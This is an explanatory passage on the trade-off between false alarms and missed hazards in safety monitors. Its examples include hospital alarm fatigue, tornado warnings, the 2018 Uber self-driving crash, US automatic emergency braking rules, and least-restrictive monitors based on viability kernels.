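Intensive care combines low precision with a heavy workload, so we should expect a strong effect there. Alarm fatigue means that staff have become so used to alarms that they respond late, inadequately or not at all. An adult patient's devices produce about 820 alarms a day, or one every 105 seconds, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version*, a study of a questionnaire on alarm fatigue, gives a lower range of 100 to 400 alarms a day per bed.

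Estimates of how many of these alarms matter also vary:

- *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* puts the share of actionable alarms, meaning those that call for staff to step in within a set time to prevent or counter a decline, at less than 23%.
- Arora, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring*, put it at 5% to 13%.
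- *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* reports that 85% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant.

People often quote these as false-alarm figures, which is a bit misleading because they also count nuisance alarms, such as one that sounds when a patient's heart rate briefly passes the limit while a nurse turns them over. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* treats "nonactionable" and "false" as the same thing, and identifies the main cause as alarm limits that don't fit the patient's condition. The distinction probably matters little for fatigue, since the nurse makes the same wasted trip either way.

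The worst outcome is a death that follows an unanswered alarm. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version* cites 566 alarm-related deaths, attributed to alarm fatigue, in databases kept by the US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. These records are good evidence that alarm fatigue sometimes leads to deaths, but they don't reliably show how often, because the databases depend on what people report and investigators may struggle to tell whether an alarm went unanswered because of fatigue or a staff shortage.

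*Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout. Alarms may contribute to burnout, but nurses who are already burned out may also find the same alarms harder to bear.

Hospitals can cut the number of alarms quite easily. Arora and colleagues review one study in which alarm limits tailored to the patient reduced false alarms by 43%, and another in which new limits, including a heart-rate range of 45 to 130 beats per minute, cut the weekly total of alarms by 89%. By one estimate, a quarter of monitored patients account for two-thirds of alarms, so adjusting the limits for a few patients can make a whole ward quieter.

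These results measure only the number of alarms, though, and a hospital could eliminate all of them by turning off its monitors. A convincing trial would also show that staff answer the remaining alarms faster, or at least that patients do no worse. The defibrillator trials met that standard because they counted deaths as well as shocks.

### Switching the monitor off

Someone who switches a monitor off loses its true alarms along with the false ones, while someone who only distrusts it can still answer the next alarm. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version* lists turning alarms down and turning them off among the ways desensitised staff respond. According to *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality*, the Joint Commission asks hospitals, in its safety goal on alarms, to have policies on disabling alarms and changing their settings.

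There are few good figures on how often people switch off monitors because of false alarms, whether in cars or hospitals. An inspector who finds a monitor switched off can't tell why its owner did it.

The possibility matters most for monitors that act by themselves. Automatic emergency braking doesn't wait for the driver, so a driver who distrusts it can't weaken it by responding slowly, but may be able to turn it off. If one driver in ten turned it off after some needless braking, and those drivers were otherwise typical, the 49% reduction in front-to-rear crashes measured in American cars would fall to about 44% across all drivers. A less sensitive system that prevented 46% of these crashes would then prevent more overall, provided it annoyed nobody enough to turn it off.

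### Air traffic controllers

The best-known evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from working air traffic controllers, who receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied radar tracks around 495 of these alerts in the United States, 45% of which were false. If controllers had learned to distrust the software, those at centres with more false alerts should have ignored more true alerts or responded to them later.

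Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, and responses were no slower. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were watching the traffic themselves, so the alert mostly confirmed what they already knew.

Failure to respond to an alert is weak evidence of distrust. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, and many of those alerts were very brief.

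The result fits the chemical-plant experiments, where the effect shrank once people could check an alarm for themselves. The American controllers responded calmly to alerts that were right about half the time, but people may not respond that way to monitors with much lower precision. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West African upper airspace that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, a precision of 0.6%.

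### Tornado warnings and air-raid alerts

Members of the public usually can't check a warning as well as a controller can. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The National Weather Service calls this share the "false alarm ratio", which is one minus the precision and differs from the false-alarm rate. The ratio varies from place to place, so researchers can compare how people fare where it is high and where it is low.

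Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared local false alarm ratios with casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. With other factors held constant, a false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. Deaths and injuries are the effects that matter most, but casualty records can't show whether people had ignored the warnings.

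Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether people in places with more false alarms are less likely to act on tornado warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a warning what they had done. They estimated that the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower in counties where the false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the Southeast in 2016 and found no such link. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

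The first survey is stronger in one respect, because its respondents had fresher memories. The second was less able to detect an effect, because few of its respondents' counties had accurate warnings to compare against. The average false alarm ratio in those counties was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. A null result under these conditions is only mild evidence that false alarms do no harm.

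Both surveys cast doubt on the idea that people consciously learn to distrust the warnings. Lim and colleagues found that people guessed, on average, that the false alarm ratio was 39%, less than half the true figure, and that their guesses didn't correlate with the ratio in their own county. Trainor and colleagues found much the same, even though behaviour in their sample varied with the actual ratio. Perhaps people respond to false alarms without keeping count, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way the survey didn't measure.

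People can also tire of alarms for reasons other than low precision. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track how people moved after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts in 2022. At first, movement rose sharply after an alert, apparently because people were looking for shelter. By late summer this response had faded considerably, and neither false alarms nor a switch to sheltering at home could explain the decline. The response was weakest where people had recently spent the longest time under alert.

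The researchers estimate that people's responses to the alerts prevented 35% to 45% of civilian casualties, and that another 8% to 15% of casualties in the later months would have been prevented if people had kept responding as strongly as they did at the start. Even a monitor that never raised a false alarm could wear people out if hazards were frequent enough. Making the danger more vivid may help in that case, since the response was nearly twice as large on days when the government also sent special nationwide alerts.

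### How a false alarm becomes a missed hazard

Suppose a monitor misses a share m of hazards, and people act in time on a share r of its true alarms. If they have no other way of noticing a hazard, the share of hazards that nobody deals with in time is 1 − (1 − m)r.

Suppose engineers make a monitor more sensitive, which cuts its miss rate from 5% to 1% when it is tested alone. It also raises many more false alarms. If these lower the response rate r from 95% to 85%, the share of hazards that nobody deals with rises from about 10% to 16%. These numbers are invented, but the students in the chemical-plant experiment cut their responses by far more than ten percentage points when precision fell.

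If people notice a share s of the remaining hazards on their own, the result falls to (1 − s)(1 − (1 − m)r). For an air traffic controller watching the radar, s may be close to one, in which case a fall in r would raise the result only slightly. For a nurse in another room, s is probably close to zero.

A designer therefore can't tell whether accepting more false alarms to miss fewer hazards is worthwhile without knowing how r will change. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning lead times affected tornado casualties by about the same amount. They similarly inferred that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes.

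Measuring r requires a test with real users in which hazards are about as rare as they are in practice. If half the trials contain a hazard, as in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, people will probably trust the monitor more than they would after a month of everyday use.

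## The trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms

A designer can reduce almost any monitor's false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it acts, but the monitor will then miss more hazards. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the 1950s, treats the choice of how much evidence to require separately from the quality of the evidence. Changing the requirement takes no extra resources, but improving the evidence takes better sensors or more time.

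### Scores, thresholds and the error curve

Most monitors reduce their evidence to a score, with higher scores meaning more danger. In a car, the score could be how hard the car would have to brake to stop short of the object ahead. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the score passes a threshold.

If every hazard scored higher than every safe case, a threshold between the two groups would produce no errors. In practice the groups overlap. A steel plate on the road may get a high score because it reflects radar strongly, and a pedestrian may get a low one because the camera overestimates the distance.

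Suppose the scores of safe cases follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of hazards follow a curve of the same shape centred on 3, or on 4 if the car has better sensors.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, hazards centred on 3 | Miss rate, hazards centred on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 50% | 15.9% |

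With the poorer sensors, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts the false-alarm rate from 15.9% to 2.3% and raises the miss rate by the same 13.6 percentage points. No threshold makes both error rates small for these sensors. Better sensors can reduce both at once. With hazards centred on 4 and a threshold of 2.5, the monitor would raise false alarms in 0.6% of safe cases and miss 6.7% of hazards.

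The ROC curve covers every threshold, from one so high that the monitor never raises an alarm to one so low that it always does. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along this curve. Better evidence raises the whole curve, so the monitor catches more hazards at any false-alarm rate. The detection score that Dixon and colleagues used to compare their students, d′, is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations.

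Averaging several readings can raise d′. If their errors are independent, raising d′ from 3 to 4 takes about 1.8 times as many readings. Averaging helps little if the same stray reflection corrupts every reading. Collecting more readings also takes time, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels two metres in every extra tenth of a second.

A carmaker that announces fewer false alarms may have built a better monitor or just raised the threshold for an alarm. Hyundai's recall remedy, which brings the timing of braking closer to what drivers expect, could involve a better monitor, a higher threshold, or both. To tell which, someone would have to compare missed hazards before and after the change.

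### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability of a hazard given everything the monitor has measured, C_miss the cost of missing a hazard and C_false the cost of a needless intervention. For simplicity, treat correct decisions as free. Intervening then costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and doing nothing costs p × C_miss. Intervening is cheaper when

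p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the monitor should intervene whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. At that threshold, it raises 1,000 false alarms for every real hazard, and those false alarms together do as much harm as the accident it prevents.

The probability p depends on the base rate as well as the score. In the earlier example of a million checks with 100 hazards, the probability of a hazard is 0.01% before the monitor measures anything, so the monitor should raise an alarm only if its measurements make a hazard about ten times as likely. With the poorer sensors in the table, the best threshold is then about 2.27. At that threshold, the monitor catches 77 of the 100 hazards and raises about 11,700 false alarms, or about 150 for every true alarm.

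That monitor's precision is below 1%, but any other threshold would increase the total loss from its errors. If each false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the total is about 35,000 units, compared with 100,000 with no monitor. Better sensors, at their own best threshold, would catch 92 hazards and raise 5,000 false alarms, reducing the loss to about 12,700 units. So low precision doesn't prove that a designer set the threshold badly, though it may be a good reason to buy better sensors.

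The earlier condition c < qh compared the harm of acting on alarms with the harm of ignoring them, averaged over all alarms. The cost rule is stricter because it applies to each case separately. Acting on a monitor's alarms may be worthwhile overall but still do harm when the alarms are least certain, and a higher threshold would remove those alarms. The two conditions weigh harms the same way. If braking does harm c even when it is needed, a miss does only h − c more harm than a correct intervention, and the cost rule's threshold becomes c/h.

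A monitor's threshold, the probability of a hazard above which it should stop the car, is much higher when false alarms injure people. Suppose a missed hazard injures one person on average, and the annoyance of a needless stop counts as a thousandth of an injury. If one needless stop in 100 injures someone in the car behind, the average harm from a needless stop, C_false, rises from 0.001 to 0.011, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If a needless stop is as harmful as a missed hazard, the monitor should act only when a hazard is more likely than not.

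Alarm fatigue has a similar effect. If every 1,000 false alarms lead someone to ignore one true alarm they would otherwise have answered, each false alarm costs an extra thousandth of C_miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm before counting fatigue, this doubles C_false and roughly doubles the threshold.

The rule needs accurate probabilities, which are hard to get for rare events, and a judgment of how many times worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm, on which people may disagree. It also assumes that the monitor must act now or never. Often the monitor can wait and measure again, as the F-16's ground-collision system does. Waiting is worthwhile if the evidence improves faster than the chance of avoiding harm shrinks.

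### Voting among sensors

Many industrial plants have an automatic shutdown system that monitors quantities such as pressure and temperature. If one of these passes a dangerous limit, the system shuts down, or "trips", the process, for example by closing valves or cutting off fuel. Because a trip stops production, an alarm usually comes first so that operators can try to correct the problem. Engineers call a trip without a hazard a spurious trip.

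Engineers often fit several sensors and choose how many must report danger before the plant shuts down. Suppose that each sensor misses 1% of hazards and reports danger in 1% of checks when there is no hazard, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

| Sensors that must report danger | Hazards missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
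| Two of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A one-of-two system misses a hazard only if both sensors miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01. It trips falsely if at least one sensor is wrong, which happens in 1 − 0.99² of safe checks. For a two-of-two system, these two probabilities are swapped. A two-of-three system makes an error when at least two sensors are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³.

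With two sensors, changing the number of votes needed for an alarm trades missed hazards against false alarms, just as moving a threshold does. A third sensor adds evidence, so both error rates are far lower than with one sensor.

One-of-two still misses fewer hazards than two-of-three, but the difference rarely justifies the extra false trips. In a million checks with 100 hazards, one-of-two would prevent about 0.02 more misses and cause about 19,600 more false trips. It would be the better choice only if a miss were about a million times as harmful as a false trip, which might be true for a plant that could poison a town.

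These results depend heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. One technician may miscalibrate all three sensors, or the same sludge may block all the pipes leading to them. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's errors have a cause that affects every sensor at once. Two-of-three then makes each kind of error about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as before. One-of-two is affected more, missing 0.11% of hazards instead of 0.01%. Adding more sensors of the same kind can't bring either error rate below 0.1%, because the shared cause makes them all wrong together.

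Using different kinds of sensor helps, since low sun can dazzle a camera without affecting radar. But the component that combines the readings can still be a shared cause of failure. On Qantas Flight 72, an A330, two of the three air data units were working properly, but the algorithm that compared the units' readings was flawed.

### The Uber crash of 2018

Uber's self-driving test programme made the opposite error from phantom braking. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its cars, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

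Uber was concerned that its software would detect hazards that didn't exist and make the car manoeuvre violently, so its engineers added a delay called action suppression. If avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software delayed its response by one second. Meanwhile, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and Uber expected the human operator to take over. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

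If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked up to its limit only when this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
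| 5.2 | 72 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | 72 | It classifies her as a vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | It switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 72 | It classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
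| 1.2 | 70 | It predicts a collision with a bicycle, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 65 | The delay ends, and the car sounds an alert and plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 63 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed somewhat before the impact, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The recorded speeds suggest that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and that it travelled 19 of those metres during the delay. Police determined that this car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so with full braking from that point the car would probably still have hit, but at a much lower speed. Under Uber's own braking limits, it would have slowed less.

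Much of the danger had built up before the delay began. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software needed to make better use of its more than five seconds of sensor data, and changing a threshold would not have achieved that.

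The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. Uber had relied on an attentive human as the safeguard for its delay, then cut the operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, a separate monitor that could have intervened. Uber disabled it during automated driving because its radar could interfere with Uber's, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise commands from two systems. Running both would have worked like a one-of-two vote, with fewer misses and probably more false alarms. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds.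 The car would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these followed needless braking. The agency accepted that a brief delay may make technical sense in a system under development, but criticised combining it with not braking when a crash was unavoidable.

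After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay and kept Volvo's braking system switched on, and reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests that the delay had been preventing few false alarms, although by then Uber was testing improved software at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

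### Testing for both errors

The US braking rule sets pass limits for both missed hazards and false alarms, with far more tests for misses. These are the main ones, as eCFR sets them out:

| Test | Speed of the car (km/h) | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | No contact |
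| Car ahead braking at 0.3–0.5 g, 12–40 metres away | 50 or 80 | No contact |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 | No contact |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 | No contact |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 | No contact |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 | No contact |
| Steel plate on the road | 80 | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |
| Gap between two stationary cars | 80 | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |

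Some of the pedestrian tests also take place in the dark. In tests where the driver "also brakes", a machine presses the pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at about 0.4 g, to imitate a person who brakes too gently.

The regulator may choose any speed within the range, so a carmaker can't prepare for just a few of these crash tests. The car must also pass every run, because the regulator refused carmakers' request for a standard such as five passes in seven attempts. A car that avoids contact 99% of the time would have an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs. The false-alarm tests use only two scenes at one speed, so a carmaker that lowers its braking threshold to be sure of passing the crash tests may still pass the false-alarm tests.

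The rule also bars carmakers from giving drivers a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off, except in police vehicles. This would keep drivers from losing its protection because of a few needless stops, but it makes the false-alarm rate more important, since people annoyed or endangered by the braking can't opt out.

### What carmakers object to

In 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, petitioned the regulator to reconsider the rule, and so did Toyota and Volkswagen. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) contains their objections and the agency's replies. The carmakers argued that a car that must avoid all contact at high speed has to start braking earlier, when the danger is less certain. Toyota pointed out that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do, and Volkswagen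 pointed out that a pedestrian may change course and avoid the collision without the car's help.

If a car travelling at speed v brakes with deceleration a, it must start braking at least v/2a seconds before it would otherwise reach a stationary object. At 8 metres per second squared, that is 0.7 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h. Doubling the speed therefore doubles how far ahead the monitor has to predict, which gives people more time to change their minds after the prediction.

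The Alliance also submitted a simulation in which a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid a pedestrian who appeared from behind an obstruction. It argued that a human driver following behind couldn't react that fast and would probably hit the car. This danger is real, but necessary stops create it too. The argument concerns C_false, and the Alliance had no figures for how often false alarms would occur.

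NHTSA called the objections largely speculative. It also conceded that it had too little data to estimate the frequency of false alarms, and its analysis assumed that they would be no more common under the rule than in current cars. That assumption holds only if carmakers comply by improving their sensors and predictions, because lowering the threshold of existing systems would increase false alarms.

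There was some evidence that systems were getting better. In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. But these tests measured only missed hazards, so the improvement could have come partly from lower thresholds.

The agency's stronger argument was its estimate that the rule's benefits would be 17 to 21 times its costs. Extra needless braking would have to cancel about 94% of those benefits before the costs outweighed the rest. This is a good reason to have a rule of this kind, but a weaker defence of every requirement in it, because a slightly looser rule might keep most of the benefit and avoid many of the false alarms.

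Toyota and Volkswagen proposed one such change, to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that in pedestrian crashes this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, three more serious ones and one more death each year. The change would probably do little to reduce false alarms. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car that is allowed to hit the object at 10 km/h can start braking only half a metre later than one that must stop completely. At 80 km/h, that gives the monitor an extra fiftieth of a second. The change would mostly help carmakers whose cars narrowly fail a test run.

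The agency and the Alliance also disagreed about who should deal with false alarms. The agency said its two tests were never meant to be comprehensive, and that it could investigate needless braking case by case and seek recalls, as it already does. The Alliance thought it unfair to require a more sensitive system and then treat the resulting false alarms as defects. Recalls can address problems that nobody foresaw when writing the tests, but they come after drivers have encountered the fault on the road.

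### The move from 2029 to 2031

The regulator kept the no-contact requirement in November 2024, and the Alliance's president said the decision would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The Alliance went to court in January 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

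On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to comply, and small ones until September 2032. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless the agency adopts the change. Two years earlier, it had cited rapid progress as evidence that 2029 was realistic, but its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in the announcement of the proposal that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

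Safety groups objected the same day. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), called the delay unnecessary because carmakers already had more than five years to prepare and 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The group also found the decision hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to deploy self-driving cars faster, since those cars depend on automatic braking too. The National Consumers League (2026) also opposed the proposal.

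The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. IIHS explains that a system could count towards the industry's voluntary pledge by slowing the car by just 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph. Stopping without contact from 80 km/h is much harder, and a car with some automatic braking may be far from able to do it.

The delay could still lead to more deaths and injuries, because two more years of new cars could go on sale without meeting the standard. When the regulator issued the rule, it expected at least 360 fewer deaths and over 24,000 fewer injuries each year. Whether the extra time is worth this harm depends on whether carmakers use it to improve their sensors and predictions, which could reduce both missed hazards and false alarms. If they only postpone the work, they will face the same choice of threshold in 2031.

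The regulator has asked for data on false-positive braking. The most useful data would show how often cars that pass the crash tests brake needlessly per million kilometres on ordinary roads, compared with cars that fail them.

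## Intervening at the last safe moment

A monitor that applies a threshold to uncertain evidence will raise some false alarms and miss some real dangers. With perfect knowledge of its machine, it could avoid both errors by waiting until the last moment at which its fallback action still works, since the primary controller may solve the problem itself before then. To find that moment, engineers calculate the machine's viability kernel, which is the set of states from which some action can still keep it safe indefinitely.

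### A car and a wall

The standard example, which Hobbs and colleagues work through, is a car driving straight at a wall. The car's state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v towards it. The car can brake at any rate up to a maximum deceleration a.

Under full braking the car stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it covers v²/2a metres. Gentler braking always takes more room, so if full braking fails, everything else fails too. The viability kernel is therefore every state in which

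d ≥ v²/2a,

together with the states in which the car is standing still or moving away and hasn't hit the wall. Turned round, the formula gives the highest safe speed at each distance, √(2ad).

A monitor checks the car at short, regular intervals. Each time, it calculates where the driver's proposed action would take the car by the next check. If that state is inside the kernel, the monitor lets the action through unchanged. If not, it substitutes an action that keeps the car inside.

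This monitor misses no hazards. If the car is in the kernel, then by definition some sequence of actions keeps it safe forever. After the first of those actions, the rest still keep the car safe forever, so the new state is also in the kernel. The monitor therefore always has at least one action to substitute. The car starts in the kernel and never leaves it, and no state in the kernel is a collision.

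The monitor also makes no needless interventions. It steps in only when the proposed action would take the car out of the kernel, and from outside the kernel no sequence of actions avoids the wall.

The proof holds for any driver, human or machine. Engineers call such a monitor least restrictive, because one that intervened in fewer cases would let some car leave the kernel and crash. A monitor that intervenes in more cases will sometimes override a driver who could still have stopped. Whether the override is needless depends on what the driver would have done.

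Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks it ten times a second. The car needs 75 metres to stop. At 80 metres from the wall, a driver who holds the speed will be at 77 metres by the next check, so the monitor does nothing. At 77 metres, holding the speed would leave only 74, so the monitor intervenes.

The monitor also has to choose how hard to brake. Some designs switch straight to full braking, while others apply the safe action closest to the driver's own. At 77 metres, braking at about 2 metres per second squared is enough until the next check, though the car will need full braking after that. Hobbs and colleagues note that switching designs can jerk back and forth between the two controllers, which may feel abrupt to passengers and can wear out parts.

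A monitor that waits until the last safe moment has to intervene as forcefully as it can. Braking from 112.5 metres would stop the car at a comfortable 4 metres per second squared, but braking from 75 metres requires the full 6. The proof counts only collisions with the wall as harm. If hard braking may cause a crash behind, the designer has to include the following car in the model or accept that the last moment for avoiding the wall may be too late to keep others safe.

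### Rules with an order or a deadline

The rule "stay away from the wall" is about where the car is. Many rules, such as "don't enter the worksite until you have collected protective gear", also depend on what has already happened. Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, extend least-restrictive monitoring to a broad class of temporal logic rules by applying the kernel argument to histories of the system instead of states. They give each possible history a score that is zero or more exactly when the history satisfies the rule. The monitor allows a proposed action if the best score still achievable after taking it is at least zero. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the one that has the highest achievable score.

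They prove that if the rule can be satisfied at the start, it can still be satisfied after every step. But that doesn't guarantee that the system ever satisfies it. Their counterexample is a machine with two states, 0 and 1, that can move to either at each step and must eventually reach 1. Staying at 0 for one more step never makes 1 unreachable, so the monitor never intervenes, and the machine can stay at 0 forever.

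A deadline solves the problem. If the machine must reach state 1 within 60 steps, the monitor lets it idle for 59 and overrides it on the sixtieth. So and colleagues prove that the monitor guarantees the machine will follow a rule if every "until" in the rule, including every "eventually", has a time limit. The guarantee also holds for rules without an "until", such as never hitting a wall.

They tested the monitor on a small drone that had to reach a worksite within 50 steps, fetch a key before passing through doors, avoid obstacles, and keep returning to two places. The drone's own controller steered only toward the worksite, and the drone crashed. With a monitor that enforced only safety, the drone got stuck. When the monitor enforced the full rule, the drone completed the task. However, the theorem about time limits doesn't guarantee this success, because returning repeatedly has no deadline.

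A monitor for the full rule also intervenes when no accident is near, for instance to send the drone for its key. These interventions are necessary under the full rule but would not be if it only forbade crashes.

### When the model is wrong

The last-moment monitor is perfect relative to the model. In a real car, this depends on knowing the correct maximum deceleration and the exact state, and on being able to compute the kernel.

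Engineers rarely know the maximum deceleration exactly, because it changes with the tyres, the load and the road. Suppose the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, but the monitor's designers cautiously assumed 4. At 30 metres per second, the monitor then steps in at 900/8 = 112.5 metres from the wall instead of 900/12 = 75. In the 37.5 metres between the two, which the car covers in 1.25 seconds, the monitor may intervene needlessly. A driver who planned to start braking at 100 metres, at 5 metres per second squared, would have stopped ten metres short of the wall, but the monitor brakes first.

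Overestimating the car's braking is worse than underestimating it. If the designers assumed a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the monitor waits until the car is 56.25 metres from the wall. The car can't stop in that distance and hits the wall at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Designers therefore have good reason to be cautious, but their caution causes needless interventions.

Errors in measuring distance and speed have a similar effect. If the distance could be off by up to 2 metres and the speed by up to half a metre per second, the monitor has to allow for the car being closer to the wall and moving faster than measured. It then acts at 79.5 metres instead of 75, or 0.15 seconds early. This difference is small, but the calculation assumes the wall is there, and a camera or radar may detect one that isn't.

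The kernel can be too hard to compute. One way to find it is to divide the possible states into a grid and test every cell. With 100 values per quantity, the grid for the car and wall has 10,000 cells. The grid for an aircraft model with twelve quantities, for position, velocity, orientation and rotation in three dimensions, has 10²⁴. Other methods avoid the grid, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the sets they find may be much smaller than the largest safe set.

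A common workaround is to choose one fallback manoeuvre in advance and simulate it at each check. The monitor does not intervene if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a state the machine can safely maintain, such as stopped for a car or circling at a safe height for an aircraft. This takes far less computation, but small errors grow along a simulated path, so a long manoeuvre is harder to predict than a short one. The monitor also does not check for any escape other than the one it simulates.

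If the obstacle is a stalled car rather than a wall, a driver may be able to steer round it. Moving two metres sideways at 6 metres per second squared takes about 0.8 seconds, or 25 metres at this speed. A monitor that simulates only braking intervenes 75 metres from the car, although a driver with a clear lane alongside could travel another 50 metres before having to swerve. Simulating the swerve as well would remove these needless interventions, provided the monitor can detect whether the lane is clear.

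### Guarding against the worst case

Unlike a wall, other road users move. To guarantee safety around them, engineers include disturbances in the model, such as a gust of wind or sudden braking by the car in front. They then look for states from which some response keeps the machine safe whichever of these disturbances occur.

The proof that the monitor misses nothing still holds if the real disturbances stay within the modelled range, but the proof about needless interventions no longer does. Leaving the kernel meant a certain crash when there were no disturbances. Now it means only that a crash is possible, because no response is safe against every combination of events. The monitor intervenes because of that possibility, and most of the time the events that would cause a crash don't happen.

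Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. The one in front can brake at 9 metres per second squared and stop in 50 metres, while the one behind needs 75. Even if the second car reacts instantly, it has to stay 25 metres back to be safe against the hardest possible stop. Its monitor intervenes whenever the gap would otherwise shrink below that. If the car in front brakes that hard on one such occasion in 10,000, then at least 9,999 of every 10,000 interventions prevent no collision.

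A monitor has to be even more cautious when it must allow for several worst cases at once. If a slippery road, a bad sensor reading and a sudden stop each have a one in 100 chance and are independent, all three happen together one time in a million. A monitor that must be safe even then has to keep a distance that is nearly always excessive. It can safely keep a shorter distance only if it has information that rules out some of the cases, such as a measurement of the road's grip.

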